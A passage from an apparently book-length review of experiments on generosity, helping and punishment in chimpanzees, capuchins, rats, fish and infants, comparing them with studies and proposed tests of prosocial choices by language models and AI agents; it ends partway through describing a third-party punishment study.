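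The empty enclosure is the most important control. A chimpanzee might prefer the 1/1 tray just because it holds more food, and it would then choose that tray whether or not a partner was there. Its choices suggest that the partner matters only if it picks the 1/1 tray more often when a partner is present.

The chimpanzees chose 1/1 almost no more often with a partner than alone. In Louisiana they chose it in 56 per cent of trials when alone and 58 per cent with a partner, and in Texas in 48 per cent both times. None of the 18 chimpanzees chose it significantly more often with a partner. In Louisiana, putting the 1/1 option on the right nearly doubled the odds that a chimpanzee would choose it, a much bigger effect than that of a partner's presence, which raised the odds by an estimated 11 per cent at each site. The intervals for the partner's effect included zero but reached 59 per cent in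 Louisiana and 43 per cent in Texas, so the data would also fit a mild preference for feeding the partner.

The chimpanzees were tracking their own rewards. In extra trials during the Texas sessions, one tray had food only for the chooser and the other had food only for the partner's side, and the chimpanzees chose their own food more than 90 per cent of the time. These trials don't show whether they understood that their choices could also feed a partner. A chimpanzee that didn't understand this would look indifferent even if it cared about its partner.

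Researchers can test for this by opening the door so that the chooser can walk round and eat the food on the partner's side. The chooser should then pick the option that puts food there. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, a review of these methods by Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), gives a later chimpanzee study by Brosnan and others as the most worrying example. When the only food on offer was on the partner's side and the chooser had access to it, the chimpanzees got it in just 58 per cent of trials. Some of the apparent indifference in these experiments may therefore be confusion.

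More training would reduce the confusion but could also create a habit. An animal that practises with the door open gets food each time it chooses what will later be the generous option, and it may keep choosing that option once a partner is there to eat the food. An empty-cage control partly guards against this, but a strong enough habit would persist in both conditions and hide a real preference. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues prefer to test understanding during or after the main experiment.

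Keith Jensen, who later ran the raisin version of the ultimatum game, led another experiment on chimpanzees in 2006. It included an open-door test and a control in which the partner was present but could not reach the food. This control is stricter than an empty cage because animals often do more of something, especially when food is involved, just because another animal is nearby. The chimpanzees chose the generous option equally often whether or not the partner could get the food. In a similar test, pet dogs delivered more food to a familiar dog when that dog could eat it than when it could not, which shows that a positive result is possible with the stricter control.

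### The coloured tokens

In 2011 Victoria Horner, Frans de Waal and their colleagues reported that chimpanzees were generous, contrary to earlier findings. A female chimpanzee chose between tokens of two colours from a bin and handed one to the experimenter. One colour earned food for her alone, and the other, prosocial colour earned food for both her and a partner. The chimpanzees chose the prosocial colour more often when a partner was present.

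De Waal told National Geographic that earlier experiments had hidden the animals' generosity because the equipment was complicated and the chimpanzees often sat too far apart to see clearly how their choices affected each other. He said his opponents had gone from "not finding evidence for prosocial choice to thinking they had proven its absence". Horner's team also wrapped the food in paper so the sight of it would not distract the chooser.

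Critics of Horner's experiment mainly objected to its control. Michael Tomasello, who had worked on Jensen's study, told The New York Times (2011) that the results were "uninterpretable" because the sessions without a partner came last. By then the chimpanzees might have been tired of the token that brought two pieces of food. Amici, Visalberghi and Call add in *Lack of prosociality in great apes, capuchin monkeys and spider monkeys* that the control used a different pair of tokens. The two sets of sessions therefore differed in their timing and tokens as well as in whether a partner was present, and any of these three differences could explain the change in choices.

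The tokens also require the animals to remember more. A chimpanzee can see which tray has food for its partner, but it has to remember what a green or red cylinder means. Horner's animals had five training exchanges with each token, and the researchers did not test whether they had learned the difference. An earlier capuchin study by de Waal and colleagues (2008) used the same short training. The monkeys chose the prosocial token more often as testing went on, possibly because they were still learning what the tokens did. The researchers based their main analysis on the last ten choices of each session.

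Cecilia Heyes suggested an explanation that doesn't involve concern for the partner. The chimpanzees had learned to associate the rustle of paper with food, so the sound itself may have become rewarding, and the prosocial token produced more of it. A control with an empty cage can't rule this out. With no partner there to unwrap the second piece, the chooser would lose interest in the prosocial token whether it had been choosing it for the sound or for the partner's benefit.

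Amici and her co-authors tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and capuchins with both sliding platforms and tokens, and spider monkeys with platforms only. They copied most of Horner's procedure, but they used the same tokens with and without a partner and did not always run the control last. They tested only pairs that got on well, which should have made generosity easier to find, but found no compelling evidence of it in any of the six species.

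Some later results were more favourable. According to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023), researchers who seated the two animals closer together found that chimpanzees, much like seven-year-old children, chose the generous option under some conditions. The children chose it only when their own reward was the better one. Both became more generous after others had been generous to them. Five-year-olds did not choose generously at all, so animals are not alone in failing this test. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees* (2018) reports that when six chimpanzees, tested in mother-and-offspring pairs, could feed only themselves, only the other or both, they chose to feed both 79 per cent of the time. When they could not feed both, they preferred to feed themselves.

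Together, these studies make it plausible that chimpanzees sometimes feed a partner when they lose nothing by it and the set-up is easy to understand. The evidence about their motives is poor. House and colleagues (2014), in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees*, point out that an animal might provide food because it hopes for something in return or wants to avoid a fight.

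Tokens can also weaken a preference that animals show with food. Brosnan and Houser's capuchins could pull in a tray or leave it. With food on the tray, they pulled somewhat more often when a partner was there, provided the partner got only cucumber. With bolts and washers on the tray, the partner's presence made no difference. The effect with food was itself weak, since it would not have passed the researchers' stricter threshold for running several tests at once. Brosnan and Houser still suggest that tokens may lack the emotional pull of food, and note that animals usually have weaker preferences between tokens than between the foods themselves.

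### Real tokens for a language model

In December 2022, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tried to give language models something real to keep or share. OpenAI charges its customers by the token, which here means a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. The experimenters promised the models these tokens, which would pay for running the models. They described the study in the preprint *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023).

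In the first task, which involved no one else, a model chose how many tokens to receive from a given range. Some prompts asked how much it would accept, and others how much it would refuse. Using both wordings was a good precaution, because a model that always named the biggest number would take everything under one wording and nothing under the other. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the most capable model in the study, chose the largest payoff in 92 per cent of trials, and did so more reliably as the stakes rose. Every other model did so in fewer than half of its trials.

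The models then played dictator games, in which they could share tokens with another AI model, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The model text-davinci-003 gave away a median of about 30 per cent of its tokens. It gave substantially more to other AI models than to the experimenter or a charity.

The task without a recipient serves partly the same purpose as the empty cage. The model kept nearly everything when nobody else could benefit and gave some away when somebody could, so it was not just careless with tokens. But the model also had a different decision to make in each task, how much to accept or refuse in one and how much to share in the other. Horner's control had a similar weakness, because the tokens changed along with the partner. A closer control would keep the dictator game's exact wording and send the shared tokens to an account that nobody owns.

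AI models may have received larger gifts because tokens that pay for running a language model are more obviously useful to a language model than to a charity, rather than because of favouritism. The researchers could check this by making the gift something every recipient can use. In the ultimatum games described earlier, which used dollars, some models offered more to people than to AIs and others offered less.

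The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published a version of the study in 2025. According to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the study found that language models "simulate" altruism in certain social experiments. This is a more careful claim than the preprint's description of AI agents responding to real incentives. A model can simulate a generous person without losing anything.

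Newer models don't follow text-davinci-003's pattern consistently. In the dictator games already described, where the sums existed only in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 almost always kept everything, while several other models gave about half.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, used a trust game to test ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in late 2023 and early 2024. A sender and a receiver each start with 12 points. The sender can pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver may then return some points. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a selfish sender who expected this would send nothing. All three models sent and returned points, even when told to be selfish.

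But the same model played both sides, many times in a single reply. The two players have 24 points between them if the sender keeps its 12, and 48 if it sends them all. A model that counted both accounts as its own should therefore send everything, even without trust or generosity. Telling the models to be selfish or unselfish also changed their choices more than switching models or games did, and their reactions to changes in the rules seemed random. FL and NN, by contrast, changed what they bought when the price of apple changed.

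### What a gift costs the giver

Johnson and Obradovich's results don't settle whether the tokens mattered to the model. Suppose a model gives weight *w* to each token it receives and weight *v* to each token the other player receives. Giving one away loses *w* and gains *v*, so the model should give if *v* is larger than *w*. A gift is therefore evidence about which weight is larger, but not about the size of either. If *w* is zero, the model loses nothing by giving, so even the slightest preference for the other player's gain is enough to produce a gift.

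The task without a recipient was supposed to establish that *w* was above zero. Taking 100 tokens instead of 50 is worth 50 × *w* to the model. Since nothing favours the smaller amount, the model should take 100 if *w* is positive, however small it is. The 92 per cent rate therefore fits a model with a strong preference for tokens, a weak one, or none at all if it treats the question as a puzzle with a correct answer. The higher rate at higher stakes is slightly better evidence of a preference, because a model indifferent to tokens has no reason to choose differently when more are at stake. But larger numbers might also make the expected answer more obvious.

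The experiment doesn't include a trade-off. Chen's capuchins had to give up gelatin or grapes to get more apple, so their choices showed how much they wanted each food. To learn whether a token, a point or a promised sum is a reward for a language model, a researcher needs to make the model give up something else to get it.

One way to measure how much an animal wants a reward is to see how much it will work for it. An animal that pulls a lever many times for a grape but only a few times for cucumber wants the grape more. Belotti and colleagues found no such effect when they offered language models money. This is evidence against treating promised money as a reward, but it is not conclusive, because a model that already does its best on every task can't try harder. Optional work would be a better test. A model could finish the assigned task and then choose how many dull extra items to process,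 for one point each in some sessions and ten in others. If it does the same number either way, the points are probably not why it does them.

Researchers could also test whether a model will trade some other goal it already pursues for points. Assistants generally try to give complete answers, so a researcher could offer points for a shorter, less useful one. If a model refuses to leave out an important detail for 10 points but agrees for 1,000, the researcher could measure the points' value in terms of helpfulness and estimate how much the model gives up when it gives away 500. The prompt should not tell the model to maximise its points, because then it might make the trade only to follow instructions. The exchange rate should also stay roughly the same when the points have a different name. A model whose generosity changes between "BTC" and "Bitcoin", as Gemini's did, would probably fail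 that test. Researchers can similarly check whether a model punishes someone less when it has to give up more to do so.

Choices that respond to prices would also be evidence, and Chen's experiment would be easy to adapt for an AI agent. Suppose web searches and code runs cost one credit each, and an agent with 12 credits for a research task buys six of each. The researcher then halves the price of a search and cuts the budget to nine credits. The same purchases would now cost 3 + 6 = 9 credits, so the agent could repeat them. An agent that splits its credits evenly out of habit would spend 4.5 on each and get nine searches, as AG did with apple. An agent that responds to the price would spend clearly more than half its credits on searches, as FL and NN did on apple.

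A capuchin eats its apple within seconds, and it can learn that a particular person doesn't deliver. Promises to a language model are also a problem because a model that answers one question about sharing tokens has usually finished running before anyone could pay it, so it can't tell an honest promise from a false one in the same words. Ou and colleagues cite a later study by Johnson and Obradovich in which language models responded to actual incentives in a trust game. That study is relevant, but a model can learn that a stake is real only from what it reads, so it may be responding to the word "real". An agent that works over many rounds could learn whether promises are kept. One experimenter could always add the promised credits to its balance, and another could make the same promises but never add them. If the agent came to work or trade only for the one who paid, the credits would have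 some influence on its behaviour beyond the wording of the offer.

Even then, the agent might want credits only because they help with its task. Giving half of them away would be a sacrifice, since the agent would have fewer searches left and might do worse work. But much of the loss would fall on the user, who assigned the task and paid for the searches.

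## Helping without being asked

A helper can give up time or effort instead of food or tokens. Psychologists call it instrumental helping when one individual acts so that another can reach a goal it is failing to reach alone. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues define helping as an act that immediately leaves the helper worse off and benefits only the recipient, which makes it a form of altruism. Experimenters have put infants, chimpanzees and rats near someone with a problem and recorded what they did. Helping is hard to tell apart from play, habit, obedience and self-interest, which can all produce the same action.

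### Dropped or thrown

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months. A man the infants had just met had trouble with ten simple tasks. In one, he dropped a marker on the floor and couldn't reach it. In another, he tried to put magazines into a cabinet but bumped into its closed doors.

Each task had a control in which the man did much the same thing but didn't need help. He threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped into the doors while trying to put the magazines on top of the cabinet. An infant who enjoys fetching things or opening doors should do so in both versions, while one who wants to help should do so more when the man needs it.

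In six of the ten tasks, the infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. Obedience is a poor explanation, because the man never asked for help. The infants performed 84 per cent of their helpful acts in the first ten seconds, when he looked only at the object. He then began glancing at the infant as well, and after 20 seconds he named the problem ("My marker!"). The infants got no reward or praise. According to the review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, researchers have found the same pattern in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, although how often infants help varies.

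Three young human-raised chimpanzees took similar tests with a familiar caretaker. They fetched objects 5, 10 and 9 times when she was reaching for them, and 0, 3 and 0 times in the controls. They didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem, perhaps because an outstretched arm makes a goal easier to recognise. Their successes could also be due to habit, because people had previously rewarded them for handing over objects they were holding, though not for fetching objects that were out of reach.

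### Bananas, climbing and a chained door

*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) directly tested whether self-interest motivates helping. It studied 36 sanctuary chimpanzees and 36 infants, each with an unfamiliar adult. In the chimpanzee version, one person took a stick from another and left it where only the chimpanzee could get it. The stick's owner either reached for it or just looked at it, and either offered a piece of banana in exchange or had no food. Nine chimpanzees were tested in each of the four combinations. The infants' version used a pen instead of a stick, with toy cubes as the reward.

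Both species handed over the object more often when the adult was reaching for it, and the reward made no difference. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites evidence that rewarding toddlers for helping can make them less helpful.

Next, the researchers made helping harder for the subjects that had already helped. The chimpanzees had to climb to a passage 2.5 metres up, and the infants had to get past a row of obstacles. Both kept helping, but now equally often whether or not the adult was reaching. Warneken and colleagues suggest that the subjects had learned in the first experiment that the adult wanted the object. They may be right, but the result fits a habit of fetching just as well, because reaching no longer made a difference.

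*Direct cost does not impact on young children’s spontaneous helping behavior* (Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker, 2014) offers clearer evidence that children help even when they lose something by it. In the study, 45 four-year-olds had the chance to help an adult get a reward out of a box. Children were no less likely to help when told that they would miss out on the reward if they did.

Warneken's group also tested nine chimpanzees with a partner of their own species. A chain kept the partner from opening a door, and only the subject could release the chain. When there was food behind that door, the partner tried to get in. In the control, the food was behind a different door, which neither animal could open. The subjects released the chain more often when this would help the partner. Between the first two and last two trials, releases rose from 67 to 89 per cent when there was food behind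 the chained door, and fell from 56 to 39 per cent in the control.

Past rewards for giving things to people can't easily explain this helping, because the skill was new. The subjects also didn't beg for a share of the food afterwards. Some releases in the control trials may have been attempts to help too, since the partner approached the chained door in 47 per cent of those trials.

### Tools on request

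Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, put pairs of chimpanzees in adjoining booths with a hole between them. One needed a stick to pull in a container of juice and the other needed a straw to drink juice, but each had the other's tool. Tools changed hands in 59 per cent of trials. When both chimpanzees already had the right tool, this almost never happened, so they weren't just passing objects around in play.

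Of the 170 transfers, 74.7 per cent followed a request, such as an arm through the hole, and 14.7 per cent were voluntary. In the rest, the partner took the tool. Some of the giving on request may have been obedience, with low-ranking chimpanzees handing over a tool to avoid trouble. In the three pairs of unrelated females, none of the 36 transfers from the lower-ranking animals was voluntary, while all 12 from the higher-ranking animals were. But mothers and their offspring gave each other tools at similar rates. They also kept giving when the experimenters fixed the roles for 24 trials, so the giver could expect nothing back in the short term.

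Yamamoto and colleagues also concluded that watching a partner struggle did not prompt voluntary help. Givers who had seen their partner reach for the juice without a stick passed one voluntarily in 14.9 per cent of those trials, which the researchers compared with 14.7 per cent overall. But the overall figure is a share of transfers. As a share of trials, it is 8.7 per cent (25 of 288). Voluntary help was therefore somewhat more common after a visible struggle, although that comparison relies on only seven cases.

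Other chimpanzees have helped less. Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, found that chimpanzees passed only two tools, both from a mother to her daughter, while pairs of female bonobos sometimes passed them. The chimpanzees did not pass tools even when doing so would have earned the giver a reward. A selfish animal that understood the task should have passed the tool to get the reward, so the chimpanzees' failure to help is weak evidence of selfishness.

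### Rats and the trapped cagemate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, shut one rat in a narrow tube and left its cagemate free outside. The free rat could push the door open, but needed about a week to learn how. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were opening the door regularly. Only 5 of 40 did so in the controls, which used an empty tube, a tube holding a toy rat, or an empty tube with the cagemate loose behind a screen. When there was also a second tube containing five chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes about equally fast, and the rats they released got 1.5 chips on average.

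Opening the door also gives the free rat company, so it may be acting out of self-interest. To rule this out, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues released the trapped rat into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door, but all nine had learned to do so when it brought them company. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) started with the separate arena, and rats that had not first learned to open the door for company did not learn to free the other rat.

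Habit could explain the difference. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* describes rats that kept opening the box after it no longer held a rat. Over about four weeks of testing in the 2011 experiment, though, the rats stopped opening an empty tube but kept opening one with a cagemate inside. If habit were the only cause, they should have stopped opening both.

A better control keeps another rat present and changes only whether it needs help. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* cites an experiment in which rats opened a door for a rat in a pool of water, but not for a rat in the same pool without water. It also reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug opened a container to get chocolate but did not free a cagemate. Both results suggest that distress matters, but it may be the helper's own distress, and a rat that opens a door to calm itself is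 acting partly for its own sake. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accept this possibility.

Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, including Silberberg, doubt that the tube causes distress at all in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (2024). They locked rats in a tube in four sessions. In a fifth, they left the tube open, and the rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. Rats burrow, so they may like tubes. They may like an open tube but dislike a locked one, although after four locked sessions these rats had little reason to expect the tube to stay open. The pool experiment avoids this dispute.

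### When the same action does harm

In all these experiments, the subject could act or do nothing, and acting either helped or had no effect. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (Tennie, Jensen and Call, 2016) added a version in which the same action did harm. A chimpanzee could release a wooden peg connected to a food box in another room. For six chimpanzees, this unlocked the box so that a partner could shake food out, while for seven others it locked the box.

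At first, the two groups released the peg in 83 and 86 per cent of trials, but both lost interest. Testing only the first group would have suggested a strong initial urge to help. The researchers then let the chimpanzees walk round to the box and feed themselves. The first group learned to release the peg (96 per cent of trials) and the second to leave it alone (0 per cent). When tested with a partner again, both groups rarely touched it. Tennie and colleagues argue that a partner's activity draws attention to the apparatus, an effect called stimulus enhancement, and that the resulting interest can produce help as a by-product.

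Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, replied that the chimpanzees in the first experiment had not understood the apparatus. In the second, chimpanzees in the harmful version could have learned to ignore the peg without learning that it blocked the food. Melis and colleagues also argued that the partner's need was hard to see. In six earlier studies, chimpanzees had helped considerably more when a partner signalled a need.

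In *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’* (2018), Jensen, Tennie and Call said that partners' signals in their second experiment made chimpanzees in the helpful version less likely to release the peg. Their table doesn't support that, since the release rates were 9 per cent with a signal and 6 per cent without. The difference is small and the estimates are imprecise, so signals probably had little effect either way.

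Stimulus enhancement explains the first peg experiment well but the chained door less well. If a moving chain attracted the subjects, they should have released it more when it moved more, but Melis and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. An out-of-reach stick doesn't move, so movement can't have drawn subjects to it. The peg experiment therefore doesn't overturn the earlier findings, but its harmful version is a control that the earlier experiments lacked.

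### AI helpers with an assigned goal

Some AI tests look much like the infant experiments. In Online Watch-And-Help, which Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built in a simulated home, a main agent does a chore such as setting the table. A helper agent has to work out what the chore is and speed it up. The helper's expected reward is:

probability that the main agent's goal has been met − cost of the helper's action

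NOPA, the researchers' own helper, scores each possible contribution by multiplying the time it would save by the probability that the main agent needs it. It then subtracts penalties for the helper's steps and for disturbing the home. For example, if fetching a plate would take the main agent 20 steps and the helper 8, the helper could save 12 steps. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, and ignoring disturbance, fetching the plate scores 0.8 × 12 − 8 × 0.1 = 8.8 if the main agent has an 80 per cent chance of needing it, but only 0.4 if the chance is 10 per cent. When NOPA can't tell which table the plates are for, it may hand them to the main agent instead of choosing a table.

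This help is sophisticated, but the researchers gave the helper its reason to help. Helping is its only goal, so it has no work of its own to set aside, whereas an infant could have ignored the marker and kept playing.

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) cites the infant experiments as an inspiration for its test, CHAIC. The simulated partners include a child who can't reach high shelves, a wheelchair user blocked by furniture, and a frail person with a sixth of the usual strength. The helper must recognise these limits from what it sees. The test's main score is the share of target objects that the pair delivers, so a helper that ignored its partner and carried everything itself could score very well.

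In an earlier experiment, described in *Training an Interactive Helper*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained one agent solely to maximise another's reward, without telling it which objects the other was supposed to collect. The helper raised the average reward from 5.99 to 9.29 out of 10 and cut the other agent's moves from about 29 to 4.

These tests measure whether an agent can recognise a goal and find a useful way to contribute. The chimpanzees may have lacked this skill when they failed to help with the cabinet. An agent needs the skill to help well, but having it is not evidence of a wish to help.

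### A city of 225 agents

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, gave agents interests of their own. In each run, 225 copies of one language model lived in a simulated city with nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's personal reward depended on how full its block was, written here as *d*:

- 2 × *d*, if the block was at most half full
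- 1.5 − *d*, if it was fuller than that

With 25 agents in every block, each agent gets 1 and the total is 225, the highest possible. An agent gets 0.9 in a block that is 60 per cent full and 0.8 in one that is 40 per cent full, so it may prefer a crowded block even when moving to an emptier one would raise the total.

Li and colleagues classified moves by how they changed the mover's reward and the total reward. A move that raises the total is "costless altruism" if the mover's reward stays the same and "altruistic sacrifice" if it falls. The table's "altruistic" columns combine these two types. "Egoistic" moves lower the total without lowering the mover's reward. Some runs had a message board where agents could post and like messages.

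| Model | Altruistic, no board | Egoistic, no board | Altruistic, with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.0% | 63.6% |

The last three models always reached the best possible arrangement, and Li and colleagues call them "Altruistic Optimizers". Without the board, the first three reached only 86 to 93 per cent of the best total. The researchers call these "Adaptive Egoists" because the board made two of them more altruistic.

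Counting sacrifice together with altruism that involves no loss hides how often an agent accepted a loss, which is the most important number here. The researchers separate the two only by shading in a diagram. They describe one clear sacrifice, in which a DeepSeek-R1 agent moved even though its own reward fell from 0.98 to 0.96. The total reward rose by 1.40, so the other agents together gained 1.42, or 71 times what the mover lost.

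An o1-mini agent declined to make a much larger sacrifice. Moving would have cut its reward by 0.52, from 0.88 to 0.36, while the others gained 0.92, raising the total by 0.40. These examples don't show that DeepSeek-R1 would have made that sacrifice. But the models do seem to differ when little of their own reward is at stake, because the same o1-mini agent had earlier moved to gain 0.02 while expecting the total to fall by 1.44.

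The percentages may also be based on very few decisions. Gemini's figures without the board exactly match 7 altruistic moves out of 13, and a city that starts fairly balanced needs few moves. The labels are less stable than Li and colleagues suggest. When the prompt told agents to think ahead about one another's reactions, o1-mini's share of egoistic moves fell to zero without the board but rose to 24.4 per cent with it.

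The altruism was also partly prompted. Every version of the prompt gave the formula for the collective reward, and the main version told agents to consider both the collective reward and their own when explaining their choice. This is less direct than telling an agent to help, but it suggests that the collective reward should count. A version that described only the personal reward, and left agents to notice the effect on their neighbours, would be closer to the infant test.

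The agents in Yadav, Black and Sourbut's experiment also had tasks of their own, but an agent that shared information might have done so to get some in return.

### A test for an assistant with its own work

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to check 40 invoices and allows it 40 tool calls, one for each invoice. A second agent, working for a different company, uses the same shared workspace. The activity log shows that the second agent's job keeps failing because it needs a file in a folder it can't open. The first agent could move the file without being asked, but this would take four calls and leave four invoices unchecked. The workspace rules let any agent move files. Without that permission, the first agent might leave the file alone only out of respect for limits.

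The other conditions each change one thing:

| Condition | What changes | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| No need | The second agent put the file there on purpose and has finished its job | A habit of tidying up |
| Request | The second agent asks for the file | Obedience, if the first agent helps only here |
| Spare calls | The first agent has 44 calls | Helping only when it costs nothing |
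| Same user | Both agents work for the same user | Helping only to serve the user |
| Harmful move | Moving the file would stop the second agent's job | Acting on whatever the log makes noticeable |

The "no need" condition corresponds to the marker thrown on purpose. If the agent moved the file in 40 per cent of runs when the other agent needed it and 35 per cent when it did not, need would account for only five percentage points. The "harmful move" condition corresponds to the peg that locked the box. An agent that also moved the file in this condition would either not care about the effect or not understand it.

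To check a model's understanding, experimenters can give separate copies of it the second agent's job and see whether they move the file. Copies with no memory between runs can't carry a habit from this check into the main test, whereas chimpanzees that practise with the door open can.

The "Request" condition matters especially for an assistant, because post-training rewards it for doing what people ask. If it helped in 90 per cent of runs with a request and 5 per cent without one, its behaviour would resemble that of Yamamoto's chimpanzees, and would be evidence that it responds to requests more than that it cares about the other agent. Even a high rate without a request could come from a trained habit of helping that extends to anyone in the workspace.

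The hardest part of the design is making the agent itself give something up to help, because unchecked invoices mainly hurt the user. An agent that ignores the stranger's problem may therefore be loyal to its user, and one that solves it is helping at the user's expense. The experimenter could instead let the agent finish the invoices and then give it ten calls to use as it likes. Earlier sessions, with nobody in need, would show whether it reliably uses them for something, such as rechecking its work or reading about a topic. If it does, moving the file would mean giving up part of an activity it had chosen. If it usually leaves the calls unused, the test can measure only help for which the agent gives up nothing.

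## Bystanders who pay to punish unfairness

A bystander who sees unfair treatment can help the victim or give something up to penalise the offender, which is called third-party punishment. Revenge by a victim and punishment that later benefits the punisher can look much the same, but neither is evidence of concern for how others are treated. People punish as bystanders, while chimpanzees apparently don't. Many language models punish very readily as bystanders, often over the slightest inequality and with little regard for how much they give up.

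### Revenge, investment and punishing for others

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, gave chimpanzees a rope that collapsed a table and dropped its food to the floor, where no chimpanzee could reach it. When another chimpanzee stole the food by sliding the table away, the victim collapsed the table 50 per cent of the time, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. When chimpanzees could see the food but not reach it, they collapsed the table about 30 per cent of the time, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating the food, as Kenneally reports in *Simian crime and punishment*. Frustration may explain the 30 per cent, and theft the increase to 50 per cent. The chimpanzees took revenge on thieves but did not punish others just for having more.

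The victim gave up little by taking this revenge, because it had already lost the food and only had to pull a rope. The chimpanzees almost never collapsed the table while they were eating from it.

Capuchins punish more readily. *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) describes a similar experiment at Yale, in which capuchins collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food. Collapsing the table fits the economists' idea of inequity aversion better than refusing cucumber does, because it takes away the partner's food and so closes the gap.

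Punishment can also benefit the punisher in the long run. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer the client's mucus, and a client that loses mucus tends to leave. When a male and a female clean together, the first to cheat gets the mucus, but both lose the client. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior*, a review, explains that males, which are larger, may chase females that cheat, and that females cooperate more when cleaning with a male than when cleaning alone.

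Researchers reproduce this in aquariums with a plastic plate in place of the client. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (2021), the plate held 12 pieces of flake food and 2 of prawn, which the fish prefer. As soon as the female ate a piece of prawn, the experimenters removed the plate. They then let the male out of his compartment and watched for about 30 seconds to see whether he punished her.

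In 2010 Nichola Raihani and her colleagues described the males' behaviour as third-party punishment that benefits the punisher. The male is a third party in the sense that the female cheats the client, not him. But when she cheats a real client, he loses a meal, and he can expect more food if she behaves better next time. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012) therefore treats punishment as an investment, which requires no concern for the client.

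Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, tested for punishment without such benefits. One chimpanzee stole food from another while a third watched and could collapse the table holding the food. Dominant chimpanzees retaliated when a thief took their own food, but not when it took another's, even if the victim was a close relative. Bystanders collapsed the table no more often after a theft than after an experimenter had taken the food, according to National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*. The need for a large sacrifice can't explain why bystanders didn't punish, because they could never reach the food themselves and would have lost only a little effort by collapsing the table.

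Chimpanzees sometimes intervene in one another's disputes. Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* describes a group task in which chimpanzees cooperated 3,565 times over 94 hour-long sessions. Third parties, usually dominant chimpanzees, intervened 14 times. They may have had something to gain, since they could use the same apparatus as the freeloaders. Chimpanzees also break up fights, but *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* classes this as policing, not punishment, because the intervener doesn't single out either side.

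Humans seem to start punishing antisocial behavior as bystanders in infancy. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) showed eight-month-olds characters on a screen. If an infant looked at a character, a stone crushed it. Over five experiments with 120 infants, they found that infants used their gaze to punish characters that had behaved antisocially. The infants gave up nothing by looking, so the study doesn't show that they would punish at a loss to themselves.

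In 2004, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher introduced the standard test of whether adults will pay to punish unfairness to others. One player divides a sum with a second, and a third player, whose earnings don't depend on the division, can pay to reduce the first player's earnings. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014) used a related game in which one player entrusted money to another, who could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. People punished stingy players less often, and spent less on it, as bystanders than as victims. But bystanders still punished when the offender would never find out and so couldn't learn from it. They punished more when the offender would find out, so deterrence probably mattered too.

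### Paying to punish a 16:14 split

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran a version of Fehr and Fischbacher's game with people and four language models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.

The main experiment had 1,017 human participants. Liu and colleagues simulated each of them on four models by putting the person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires into the prompt. This produced 4,068 simulated participants, although they are only four models playing many roles. Including follow-up experiments, the study covers 1,159 people and 796,100 decisions, about 64,000 of them made by people.

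The game had 60 rounds. In each one, two players had earned 30 points together, and the first had proposed a split of 15:15, 16:14, 17:13, 18:12, 19:11 or 20:10. The observer had 10 points and could keep them all by accepting the split, or pay that round's price of 0 to 9 points to cut the first player's earnings to zero without changing the second player's share. Every split appeared once at every price. The players were new each time, so the observer had no reason to punish them to change their later behaviour. The observer also rated its emotions before and after deciding, on scales from −100 to 100 for how positive and how intense they were.

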